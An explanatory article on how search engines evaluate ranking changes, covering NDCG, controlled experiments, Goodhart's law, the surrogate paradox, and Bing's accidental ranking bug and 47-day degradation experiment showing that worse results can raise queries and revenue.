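# Engagement metrics that reward worse search results

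## How search engines decide whether a change is an improvement

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product, such as the number of searches they make, links they click or days they return. Search companies watch these metrics closely, partly because they sell advertisements beside the results and partly because they cannot see directly whether a person found what they wanted. But in search, engagement can rise when the results get worse. Someone who gets poor results may search again, or may click an advertisement because it now looks like the best thing on the page. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, made the results worse but raised both queries and revenue.

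The way a search company tests changes could lead it to mistake worse results for better ones. A results page contains both organic results, which are unpaid links that a ranking algorithm picks and orders, and advertisements, which advertisers typically pay for by the click. Engineers constantly adjust the ranking algorithm. For example, an engineer might propose a change that favours pages with clear instructions.

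### Grades from human raters

Search companies usually start by having paid raters judge the results. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes this process at Google, which had more than 10,000 raters at the time. Google takes a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries and shows raters two sets of results for each, one from the current engine and one with the change. Raters review every page listed and grade it against the query, following guidelines more than 160 pages long. In Sullivan's example, a rater grading results for "carrot cake recipe" might consider how easy the instructions are to follow and look up whether the author has a reputation as a cook. Google uses the grades in aggregate to measure how well its ranking works, and they do not directly move a page up or down.

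Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, is a popular way to turn a list of grades into one number. It gives a very relevant page more weight than a slightly relevant one, and gives any page less weight the further down the list it sits, because readers spend time and effort getting there (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025, *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*). In a common version of the formula, each page contributes its grade divided by log₂(position + 1). The divisor is 1 for the top result, about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third.

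Suppose the carrot cake query returns three pages, which raters grade from 0 (useless) to 3 (excellent). A clear recipe with photographs gets 3, a magazine article with the recipe buried near the end gets 2, and a shop's home page gets 0. The current engine lists the article first, the shop second and the recipe last. The proposed change swaps the article and the recipe.

| Position | Divisor | Current ranking | Changed ranking | Best possible order |
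|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2.00 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3.00 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 2 ÷ 1.58 = 1.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.50 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.00 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.26 |
| NDCG (total ÷ best total) | | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Both rankings contain the same pages with the same grades, in a different order. (Another common version replaces each grade *g* with 2 to the power *g*, minus 1, which gives the excellent page more weight and makes the two scores 0.73 and 0.96.) An average rise like this over the whole sample of queries would be a good reason to go on to the next stage.

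### A live experiment

Raters can't always tell what a searcher wants. Craswell and Radlinski, two researchers at Bing, give the example of "florida songs" on the company's blog. Some people who type this query want songs about Florida, and others want songs by the rapper Flo Rida. Even a well-trained rater can only guess which, whereas the searcher knows. But a searcher who lands on a page full of pop-ups may still find the fact they came for and never learn that a cleaner page existed. Search companies therefore want evidence from both raters and searchers, and they get the evidence from searchers through controlled experiments, or A/B tests.

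The company splits users at random into a control group, which keeps the current version, and a treatment group, which gets the changed one. Google usually starts by giving a new feature to 0.1% of people, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a small first trial followed by a treatment group of about 10% of users. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck is good evidence that the change caused it.

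Engineers usually judge whether a difference is too large to be luck by a 95% standard. Under that standard, two groups that see exactly the same thing will still appear to differ on a given metric about one time in twenty, so an engineer who scans a hundred metrics should expect about five false alarms. Kohavi and colleagues recommend running such dummy comparisons all the time as a check on the system.

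The company's measurements for each group use the following terms. A query is one search that a user types or speaks. Distinct queries leave out immediate repeats. If the same person enters the same words twice in a row within half an hour, Bing counts that as one distinct query. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. A task is the need that brought the person to the search engine. A click is the choice of a link on the results page. Revenue per user is a group's advertising income divided by the number of people in it.

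Someone might search for "carrot cake recipe" at nine in the morning, enter the same words again, try "carrot cake recipe no nuts", look up trains to Leeds, and then come back at two in the afternoon to search for "cream cheese icing". Software can count the five queries, four distinct queries and two sessions, but not the tasks. There are probably two tasks, one of them spread over both sessions, though only the searcher could say for certain whether the icing was for the same cake.

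Experimenters also have to choose beforehand the measure they will use to judge a change. Kohavi and colleagues call this the overall evaluation criterion, and it can be a single metric or a weighted combination of several. On some sites the choice is easy. Microsoft's MSN Real Estate site earned referral fees when visitors clicked a "Find a home" box, so the team compared six designs of the box by average revenue per user. The winning design increased that revenue by almost 10%.

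A search engine can't judge a change by revenue alone. Kohavi writes that when Bing tried adding extra links to its advertisements, the change had to increase average revenue per user without degrading key measures of user engagement. The first version raised revenue but degraded engagement, probably because the advertisements took up more of the page. The team then lowered the average number of advertisements per query until the effect on users was neutral, and the feature was still worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

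At Google, experienced engineers and data scientists review the data from every experiment before approving a launch. In 2023, the company ran 719,326 tests with raters and 16,871 experiments on live traffic, and launched 4,781 changes. At Microsoft, fewer than a third of ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, and Kohavi puts the share even lower at Bing, where earlier work had already achieved many of the possible gains. Because intuition is so unreliable, the choice of metric matters a great deal.

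### What a count of searches can mean

In live experiments, Google examines, among other things, what people click, how many queries they make, whether they abandon a query and how long they take to click. The company does not say whether it counts an increase or a decrease in each measure as an improvement, and for several of them it could be either.

Engagement metrics are hard to interpret because a search engine often does its job by sending people away. A cook who opens the first recipe and starts baking leaves a record of one query and one click. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain can read the forecast at the top of the results page and leave without clicking. In the company's records, that successful search may look the same as one by someone who read through ten useless results and gave up. Long sessions are also ambiguous. A student who makes fifteen queries in an evening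 may be following one good source to the next, or may be rewording the same question because nothing useful has come up.

Kohavi and colleagues face this directly in the case of queries per session. They would like people to need as few queries per task as possible, but since tasks are hard to identify they fall back on sessions. A rise may then mean that people have to work harder, while a fall may mean that they are giving up. Their advice is to bring the number down subject to the user completing the task, which is sensible, but completion is exactly what the records do not show. (The number they most want to see rise is a different one, sessions per user, which counts the separate sessions a person starts in a given period and was already a key part of Bing's overall evaluation criterion.)

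Clicks are also an imperfect measure of quality because, as Craswell and Radlinski point out, people tend to click whatever is near the top. A click partly reflects the user's preference for the page and partly where the engine placed it. Craswell and Radlinski treat a quicker choice of result as a sign of a better engine only if all else is equal. The company could ask people whether they found what they wanted, but a pop-up after every search would annoy them and reduce the satisfaction it was meant to measure.

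So companies use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Click-through rate (the share of displayed links that people click) and session counts are still among the usual proxies, according to *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on how to check such measures. Harry Shum, then head of research and development at Bing, wrote in an introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's post that once a search engine's machine learning is powerful enough, the choice of proxy strongly influences the results. At that point, a flaw in the proxy can make the results worse.

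### Goodhart's law

Economists met the problem in the 1970s, when central banks were trying to control inflation by controlling the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, often most severely for the measures that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that any regularity seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

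According to his later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart offered this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, not as a theory. Another example soon followed in Britain. The Thatcher government made £M3, a broad measure of money, the centrepiece of its financial strategy, although the Bank had warned that £M3's link with incomes was not reliable enough. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that £M3 then grew fast in the early 1980s, but incomes did not surge with it.

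The version of Goodhart's law that most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is shorter and easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence, but looser, because it doesn't explain why the measure should fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail. The search examples used here to illustrate them are not from that paper.

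- Regressional: a proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest score picks lucky noise as well. An engineer tests fifty rankings, launches the one with the most clicks, and finds that part of its lead disappears after launch.
- Extremal: the proxy tracked the goal over the ordinary range, and the search for higher scores leads outside it. Quick clicks may go with good results on ordinary pages, but a ranking tuned until everyone clicks within a second may mostly reward irresistible headlines.
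- Causal: the person in charge acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. Worse results make people search twice, and the query count rises while satisfaction falls.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the proxy. An engine treats links from other sites as a sign of importance, so site owners buy links.

The causal variant matters most for engagement metrics because an engineer can raise the number of queries without making anyone want to search more. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where someone's optimisation causes the breakdown. A bug like Bing's is accidental and falls outside their definition, but it exposes a gap between proxy and goal that optimisation could later widen.

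### The surrogate paradox

Even when a proxy correlates with a company's goal in the company's own data, a change can improve the proxy and harm the goal. Medical statisticians have found this problem with surrogates, early measurements that predict survival. Doctors use them because they often cannot wait years to learn whether a treatment saves lives. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts the case of a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, heartbeat disturbances associated with death from heart disease. The drug reduced the arrhythmias and won approval, but follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

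Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. Under their strict definition, a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true outcome, but the treatment's overall effect on the true outcome is negative. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as a toxic side effect.

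The problem is simpler in search, because the proxy, the number of searches, need not benefit the user. Some people search often and keep using an engine for years because they like it. Anyone who compares users will find that those who search more are more likely to stay, and may mistakenly conclude that getting people to search more would make them stay.

Invented figures illustrate the mistake. Suppose half of an engine's users make 40 queries a month, and 95% of them are still there a year later. The other half make 10 queries a month, and 60% of them stay. Across users, each extra monthly query is associated with about 1.2 percentage points more retention. The company then ships a worse ranking. Everyone has to retry some searches, so queries rise by a tenth, to 44 and 11. Some users lose patience and leave, and retention falls to 93% and 50%. Average queries have risen from 25 to 27.5.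 Based on the earlier correlation, that increase would imply a gain of about 3 points in retention, but retention has dropped by 6 points, from 77.5% to 71.5%. Heavy users are still more likely to stay, so checking the correlation again would not reveal the problem.

In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023), Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues consider the problem common in digital products. In their example, people with more free time watch more on a streaming service and are also more likely to keep their subscription. They add that the average can also mislead because a change might greatly increase viewing among people who were never going to cancel but slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling, so that total viewing rises while subscriptions fall. This is a practical worry because a few "power users" often account for most online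 activity, as *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) notes.

The better way to check a proxy is to compare experiments instead of people, and see whether past changes that raised the proxy also raised the goal. Bibaut and colleagues develop methods for doing this with a company's archive of old tests. This is difficult because most experiments barely move any metric, and the errors in many small effects can bias the answer even when the archive is very large. A large change in quality would be more informative, and the direct way to produce one is a degradation experiment, a controlled experiment in which the company deliberately gives some users worse results.

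## The Bing ranking bug that raised queries and revenue

In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues reported that a bug in an ordinary controlled experiment at Bing gave some users very poor search results, which made it close to a degradation experiment. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%.

These effects are huge for a search engine. Successful changes at Bing usually improve a key metric by 0.1% to 1%, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (2014). Kohavi and Thomke report in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that the best money-making idea in Bing's history, a new way of showing ad headlines, raised revenue by 12%, which is less than half the increase from the bug.

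The bug also appeared to advance Bing's main long-term goals, which included query share and revenue per search. Many projects had incentives to raise these metrics. Query share is Bing's distinct queries in a month divided by the distinct queries on all search engines, using counts from the measurement firm comScore. Suppose Bing handles 15 of every 100 searches. If everyone on Bing makes 10% more queries, Bing handles 16.5 out of 101.5, and its share rises to 16.3% even though nobody has switched from Google. If revenue per user rose by 30% and queries per user by 10%, revenue per search would have risen by about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). Kohavi and colleagues point out the absurd implication that, if short-term results were a reliable guide to these goals, Bing should make its search worse on purpose.

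Kohavi and colleagues call both increases significant but give no margins of error. They also don't say when the experiment took place, how long it ran, how many people were in it or exactly what the bug did to the results. So a reader can't tell whether the extra searching was fading by the end, or whether some users had already begun to leave.

Kohavi and colleagues treat the increases as real changes in what people did. This seems more likely than a counting error, though they don't publish the data that would settle it. It is reasonable to suspect faulty counting whenever a metric jumps this far. In one test on Microsoft's MSN site, a new method of suggesting searches seemed to send far more queries to Bing, until Kohavi and colleagues found that the code was sending two searches each time someone picked a suggestion. That mistake would not explain the increases from the ranking bug,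 because a count of distinct queries ignores the second copy. Search companies also tend to track ad clicks more reliably than other clicks, because they bill for them.

### Why worse results earned more money

Someone who wants to bleed a radiator might normally find a clear guide with the first query. With the bug, the page might be full of car radiators, so the person tries "bleed central heating radiator" and then "radiator cold at top", making three distinct queries for one need. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) reports that immediate repeats of the same query make up close to 10% of all Bing's queries. A count of distinct queries leaves these out, so the extra queries after the bug must have been mostly rewordings or new searches.

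The same person may also notice an advertisement for a heating engineer at the top of the page. The advertisement is no better than before, but it is about the right kind of radiator. Kohavi and colleagues attribute the extra revenue to people clicking advertisements more when worse organic results make the advertisements relatively more relevant.

The two percentages allow a rough estimate of each mechanism's contribution. Suppose 100 queries normally produce 8 advertisement clicks, and every click earns the same amount. If people made 110 queries and clicked advertisements at the old rate, there would be 8.8 clicks, a rise of 10%. A 30% rise requires 10.4 clicks, or about 9.5 per 100 queries. On these assumptions, extra searching accounts for about a third of the extra revenue, and the rest comes from people clicking advertisements more often per query.

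Another Bing experiment fits the idea that organic results and advertisements compete for the same clicks. Bing showed some users 20 organic results instead of 10 and lost revenue, then made up the loss by adding one more advertisement. The longer page also loaded more slowly, but Kohavi and colleagues believe that the ratio of advertisements to organic results mattered more. In the extreme case, a broken page shows only advertisements. This fault can set off automatic alerts for revenue that is "too good to be true", according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a 2020 textbook by Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu.

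Bing's other experiments suggest that the bug was not a fluke. Dmitriev and Wu describe a collection of past experiments that the company had labelled as good or bad for users. The person who ran each experiment and a panel of specialists agreed on its label, using user studies and feedback as well as the metrics. Queries per user, queries per session and ad click rate all matched the labels better when the team counted a fall as an improvement. Dmitriev and Wu give the same explanation as Kohavi and colleagues, that people reword their queries more when the results are bad.

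This is useful support, but it isn't fully independent. Bing's specialists chose the experiments because they were interesting, and some were included because a known bug had hurt users. The panel could also see the query counts when it chose labels. It tried not to rely on them alone, but they may have influenced any member who already believed that extra queries were a bad sign.

### Splitting up a month's queries

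Kohavi and colleagues wanted to know why a number that Bing hoped to raise over the years was such a poor guide over a few weeks. Bing can easily count its own queries, so they took that half of query share and split it into three terms:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Here "queries" means distinct queries. Sessions per user is the month's sessions divided by its users, and queries per session is the month's queries divided by its sessions. Multiplying the three terms cancels the users and sessions and leaves only the queries, so the equation holds for any search engine in any month.

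A company wants more users and wants each of them to come back more often. But it generally wants people to need fewer queries per session, because that usually means they found things faster. A rise in the total could come from any of the three terms, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which. Worse results can raise or lower the total, as an invented example shows.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
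|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| Worse results, at first | 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 2,200 |
| People come back less often | 100 | 9 | 2.2 | 1,980 |
| Five users also leave | 95 | 9 | 2.2 | 1,881 |

The 10% gain in the second row is immediate because people reword their queries as soon as they see a bad page. The losses come later, as people get used to searching elsewhere. A fall in sessions per user from 10 to about 9.1 is enough to cancel the gain, but an experiment that ends after two weeks may measure the whole gain and hardly any of the loss.

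An experiment can't measure the first term, the number of users, because the company decides how many people go into each group. An even split puts about the same number on both sides, however good or bad the change is. If the numbers are very different, something has probably gone wrong with the test. Someone who sees one terrible page and never returns still counts as a user in the treatment group, and someone who would have tried Bing on a friend's recommendation isn't in the experiment yet. Kohavi and colleagues have to assume that a better experience will eventually bring in more users, which is plausible, but they can't check it with their experiments.

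They did not observe the later rows of the table for the bug, either. They compare it to a shop that raises its prices, makes more money for a while and then loses customers to competitors. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* makes the same comparison and the same prediction, that people search more at first and then abandon the engine. The closest thing to direct evidence in the 2012 paper is in a different part, on the danger of reusing the same groups of users in successive experiments. There, Kohavi and colleagues mention a bug that gave users "a really bad experience". Three months after it ended, the affected groups had still not fully returned to their earlier levels. This may have been the same bug, but they don't say so.

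### A simple model of repeated searching

The rise in queries per session can be calculated from how often a single query succeeds. Suppose each query has a probability *p* of giving people what they need, and they keep trying until one does. Let *E* be the average number of queries per task. Everyone makes at least one query, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and they need another *E* queries on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *E*, which simplifies to *E* = 1/*p*. A group of users with *T* tasks will make *T*/*p* queries in total.

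If *p* is 0.8, each task takes 1.25 queries on average. If the results get worse and *p* falls to 0.7, each task takes about 1.43 queries, a rise of 14%. Total queries will then rise unless the number of tasks falls by at least 12.5% (0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875). Even if the company lost 10% of its tasks, which would be a serious loss for most businesses, total queries would still rise by about 3%.

In practice, some people give up, ask a friend or open a different search engine. Let *r* be the chance that someone tries again after a failed query. The average number of queries per task becomes 1 ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*) × *r*), and the share of tasks that end in success is *p* times that number.

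| Chance that a query succeeds | Chance of trying again after a failure | Queries per task | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.43 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 74% |

When people give up more easily, the same drop in quality produces a smaller rise in queries. In the third and fourth rows, queries per task rise by only 6%. We therefore can't tell much from Bing's 10% rise about how bad the results were. If *p* began at 0.8 and everyone kept trying, a fall to about 0.73 would produce it. If people gave up after half of the failures, *p* would have to fall to about 0.64. Kohavi and colleagues call the results "very poor", so the larger fall may be closer to the truth, but that is a guess.

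The last row is more troubling for anyone choosing a metric. The results are worse and people have also lost patience, so only one failure in five leads to another query. Queries per task are about 4% lower than in the third row, which looks like an improvement, but the share of tasks that fail has more than doubled, from 11% to 26%.

### Sessions per user

Kohavi and colleagues recommended that search companies not judge an experiment by distinct queries alone, or by revenue per user without other constraints. Bing instead made sessions per user a central metric, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. A drop in queries per session counts as an improvement only if people still complete their tasks, which should rule out false successes like the one in the last row of the table above.

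Sessions per user is harder to inflate by making search worse, because most retries happen within a few minutes and belong to the same session. Someone who rewords a query four times in a row adds four queries and no sessions. But a person who gives up at lunchtime and tries again in the evening starts two sessions for one task, and sessions per user did rise at first in Bing's 47-day experiment with a deliberately worse ranking. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user.

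They apply the same reasoning to the advertisements that a search engine buys to attract visitors. If the company bids according to how many queries people make in the session that begins when they click an advertisement, it could end up paying the most for its most frustrated visitors. Someone who makes many queries may have arrived at a mediocre page and be struggling to find what they need.

Later accounts of the change tend to leave out the condition about success. Kohavi and Thomke write that Bing's executives and data analysts decided to minimise queries per task or session and maximise the number of tasks or sessions. A company that applied this literally would reward changes that make people give up sooner. Partly for this reason, Bing worked on ways to measure success.

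A more practical drawback of sessions per user is that it rarely changes. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* that a good criterion must be sensitive enough to show a difference during the experiment and must be believed to have a causal effect on the company's long-term goals. Sessions per user does well on the second requirement but badly on the first. Dmitriev and Wu found that it agreed least with Bing's good and bad labels of all the common metrics they compared, because their score counts only the experiments in which a metric shows a statistically significant change.

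They think the main reason is that most people's need for web search is fairly constant, however good the results page is. Sessions per user can rise only if people who use more than one search engine bring Bing some of the searches they would have made elsewhere, and few people change that habit within a couple of weeks.

Running the experiment for longer does little to make the result for sessions per user more precise. The margin of error on a percentage change is roughly proportional to the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the square root of the number of users. For many metrics, the coefficient stays about the same as more users arrive, so the margin shrinks. But over a month, the gap between people who visit constantly and people who visit once keeps growing, and the coefficient for sessions per user grows with it. In 31 days of Bing's data,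 the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the ratio of the coefficient to the square root of the number of users changed by less than 10%. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that getting a more precise answer requires putting more people into the test each day. Two years later, Kohavi and colleagues wrote that even a site as large as Bing did not have enough traffic to get very strong evidence on this metric.

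They also say that if sessions per user did jump, they would look for a bug. For illustration, they assume that the effects of Bing's experiments follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. About 95% of experiments would then change sessions per user by less than 0.5% in either direction. A result of +2% would be eight standard deviations from the centre, with a probability of around one in a thousand trillion.

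Smaller increases are also hard to trust, because real ones are rare. Suppose only one change in 500 improves a metric, and a test detects a real improvement 80% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 500 tests will produce about 25 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real discoveries, so only about 3% of the apparent successes will be real. If one change in three improved the metric, 89% of the apparent successes would be real.

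At least one Bing experiment did raise sessions per user. Some people had unknowingly installed malware that inserted extra advertisements into the results page. In a test covering 3.8 million affected users, Bing blocked these advertisements for a treatment group. Users in that group came back more often, found results faster and were more successful. The improvement also raised Bing's annual revenue by several million dollars, but the advertisements that Bing removed were not its own.

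In the invented table of monthly queries, sessions per user had to fall by about 9% to cancel out the extra searching. If a change of half a percent is unusual, an experiment will almost never show a fall that large. An engineer who waited for total queries to fall before rejecting a change would approve nearly every bad one. So Bing had to treat even a small change in sessions per user as a sign of a much larger one to come, rather than add up the gains and losses within a test.

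### Whether this is Goodhart's law

Nobody at Bing introduced the bug to raise the number of queries, so the incident falls outside Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect. A sceptic might add that the story has little to do with metrics, because software sometimes breaks and any sensible company would notice a 30% jump in revenue, find the bug and fix it.

The accident does have one advantage as evidence. No one had picked the bug for its high score, so luck should not have inflated its effects. (Kohavi and colleagues did choose it for a paper about puzzling results, however, and a bug that left revenue flat would have been much less likely to get in.)

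The sceptic is probably right that a company would catch a change this large, but small changes are more dangerous. Suppose an engineer adds a box of suggestions that pushes the organic results slightly further down the page, and queries per user rise by 0.3%. This looks like an ordinary success. If the team launches 30 such changes over a few years, queries per user will have risen by over 9%, about as much as they did with the bug, without any single change looking alarming.

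Something like this seems to have happened at Bing. In *The Perils of Experimenting With the Wrong Metrics*, Noronha (2018) recalls that the Bing team chose the total number of queries as its measure of search quality. Teams compared versions of the page and kept the one with more queries per user. For years, they favoured features that made people search more to reach the same result, and rejected changes that got them there sooner. The page became crowded, with "related searches" and "try this instead" displayed prominently at the expense of the results. The numbers went up and the team celebrated, but users seemed more frustrated than before in interviews and other qualitative research, and they still switched to Google.

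This is Goodhart's law in the full sense, and mostly the causal kind, because the teams were raising the number of queries in a way that didn't help users. They could make the search engine worse without meaning to, just by trying many designs and keeping the ones that scored best.

Noronha's account is one person's recollection, without figures or dates, on the blog of a company that sells software for running experiments. But other evidence from Bing makes it more believable. The 2012 paper confirms that many projects had incentives to raise query share. Dmitriev and Wu found that clicks on related searches were a sensitive metric even though very few of the experiments in their collection changed that feature directly. When the main results got worse, people turned to the related searches, so the team in charge of that feature could easily have credited its own work for the extra clicks.

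The related searches may not have been helping many people, either. In one experiment on over 10 million users, Bing removed some of them from the right-hand side of the page. People clicked on other things, and the share who clicked on nothing did not detectably change, Kohavi and colleagues report. In another, with over 5 million users, Bing moved them below the advertisements at the bottom of the page. Clicks on them fell by 17%, but again the share of people who left without clicking did not detectably change. These tests suggest that most clicks on related searches would otherwise have gone elsewhere. They don't prove that the feature was useless, because some people who click on nothing have found their answer on the page.

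Noronha suggests asking whether you would be happy if a metric rose and everything else stayed the same. Queries per user fails this test, because people would be doing more work to find the same things. Sessions per user passes more easily, although extra sessions might not benefit someone with nothing new to look up.

Bing's first reported quarterly profit came in late 2015, according to Noronha. Kohavi and Thomke write that its share of searches on personal computers in the United States rose from 8% in 2009 to 23%. They give much of the credit to experiments, which helped Bing find hundreds of improvements a month. Neither account separates the effect of the metric from the effects of Bing's other changes, so the figures are weak evidence that sessions per user was the right choice.

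None of these accounts claims that the bug alerted Bing to the problem with judging search results by queries and revenue. Noronha credits feedback from frustrated users and "much soul-searching", while Kohavi and Thomke describe a discussion between executives and analysts. Kohavi and colleagues use the bug to explain why the two metrics make bad criteria, but don't say whether Bing had already stopped using them when the bug occurred.

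## Bing's 47-day experiment with a worse ranking algorithm

Bing also ran a degradation experiment that shows how people's behaviour changed as the weeks passed, which the figures for the bug can't. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes the experiment, which followed 2.2 million people in the United States for 47 days, from January to March 2011, while about half of them got a worse ranking. The paper doesn't name the search engine, but all three researchers did the work at Microsoft and thank two Bing teams for their support.

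### An older ranking algorithm

The treatment group got an old ranking algorithm, which used a simpler machine-learning model and different signals. Its NDCG was about 3 points lower, or 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. (Swapping the recipe and the magazine article in the carrot cake example changed the score by 0.12.) Everything else on the page stayed the same.

Almost every query produced a different top ten, but often only the lower results had changed, and people mostly look at the first three. But some queries went badly wrong. When people in the control group searched for "yahoo email", the page they wanted came first. The treatment group got Yahoo's home page, then an article from the advice site eHow, then a Wikipedia page, and then a result that looked right but wasn't.

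The average effect on how often people used Bing was tiny. People in the treatment group searched on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the control group. The difference is 0.335%, or about one fewer day of searching for every 67 people. The groups were so large that chance would produce a gap this big only about four times in a thousand if the ranking made no difference.

Song and colleagues found no sign that more people left Bing for good. In both groups, about 11 days separated a person's first and last active days. That is short for a 47-day experiment, and one likely reason is that Bing gives people a new identifier when they clear their browser's cookies, which makes them look in the records like people who stopped using Bing. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists unstable cookies among the reasons long tests can mislead, and here they could easily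 have hidden a small rise in departures.

### The first two weeks

People in the treatment group had to work harder from the start. On the first day they made 3.66 unique queries per session, about 2.5% more than the control group's 3.57. The increase then settled at around 1% for the first two weeks. People in the treatment group also waited less time between queries, which usually means that someone disliked the results and tried again. In one pair of sessions, a person in the control group searched for "free credit report" and went straight to a page from the Federal Trade Commission, while a person in the treatment group needed three queries to reach it.

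The query success rate also fell immediately, and stayed roughly 2% to 3.5% below the control group's. Song and colleagues count a query as successful if the person clicks a result and stays on it for more than 30 seconds. Dmitriev and Wu point out that this definition misses people who read the answer on the results page or browse quickly through many pages. These are serious problems when a test adds a new feature to the page, but they matter less here because both groups had the same layout and only the ranking differed.

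Sessions per user, the measure that Bing trusted most, rose for three days and then gradually declined. Song and colleagues had expected it to drop within days, but the loss took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

Part of this delay comes from using running totals, which react slowly. For each day of the experiment, they added up each person's sessions since the first day and compared the two groups' totals. Suppose a change raises sessions by 0.4% on each of the first three days and lowers them by 0.2% every day after that. The harm begins on day four, but the total doesn't fall back to the control group's level until day nine, and after two weeks it is only about 0.07% below. *It’s About Time* (2024) shows that two experiments on the same change can therefore give different results if they stop on different days or if people join them at different rates.

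The early rise might also have been luck. Kohavi and colleagues found that running totals often seem to follow a trend even when a change has no effect, and one four-day "trend" in their paper came from a comparison of two identical versions. With no real effect, the first day's result still has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would cover 95% of results after three weeks. As more days are added, the total drifts back towards zero, and the team may think that users are warming to the feature or tiring of it.

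Song and colleagues write in their conclusion that engagement "increased significantly" at first. Their results support this for queries per session, but they don't report a significant early rise in sessions per user. The later loss is much harder to attribute to chance. A chance early rise would fade towards zero as the test went on, but the overall difference fell below zero and kept falling until it was significant. The margin of error on sessions per user also hardly shrinks during a test, so the loss probably became significant because it grew, not because the measurement became more precise.

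### People who met the worst results

Most of the 2.2 million people rarely or never saw a really bad page, so Song and colleagues looked separately at some who had. After the experiment, they collected queries that people in both groups had made, leaving out the rare ones. Raters graded the top ten results from each ranking on a five-point scale. The researchers then kept the queries, about 450 in all, for which the old ranking's NDCG on the top three results was at least 0.6 lower than the other ranking's.

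A gap of 0.6 is very large. Suppose only one page is useful for a query. With the formula from the carrot cake example, the top three results score 1 if that page comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes third. Moving the page from first to third would lower the score by only 0.5, so a gap of 0.6 would require it to drop out of the top three.

Song and colleagues then picked people who first made one of these queries after the third week, to compare each person's behaviour before and after. This left 5,134 people in the treatment group and 5,287 in the control group, about 0.5% of everyone in the experiment. The control group had made the same kinds of queries but seen good results.

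The treatment and control groups behaved alike for the first three weeks. Then the treatment group made more unique queries than the control group for six or seven days, and after that it made fewer, eventually by as much as 30%. Its daily sessions per user were about 5% lower within the first few days and 20% lower at the worst point. Its queries became longer for about a week, as people added words to get better results, and then shorter than before.

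Navigational queries, which are searches for a site the person already has in mind (such as "facebook"), also became a larger share of the treatment group's searches. The share had been about 40% in both groups. In the treatment group it began to climb within three days and reached 64% on day 40.

The biggest figures come from single days, when fewer than 5,134 people may have been searching. The treatment group's averages before and after they met the bad results show smaller changes:

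| Treatment group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily sessions per user | 3.03 | 2.82 | −7% |
| Daily unique queries per user | 9.29 | 8.48 | −9% |
| Navigational share of queries | 42% | 52% | +10 points |
| Words per query | 2.33 | 2.29 | −2% |
| Queries with at least one click | 84.4% | 83.6% | −0.8 points |

(Song and colleagues give slightly different percentages, such as 7.47% for sessions, because they divide each change by the later value instead of the earlier one.)

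The paper rescales every absolute figure to protect Microsoft's data and doesn't give the formula. If the rescaling only multiplied each figure by the same constant, the percentage changes are still correct. If it also added a constant, the percentages are off by an unknown amount. The direction of each change should be right either way.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of clicks, so we can't tell how they changed over time. According to the text, the share of queries with a click dropped during the first week and then recovered as people made more navigational queries, but the chart's caption describes a rise followed by a sudden drop.

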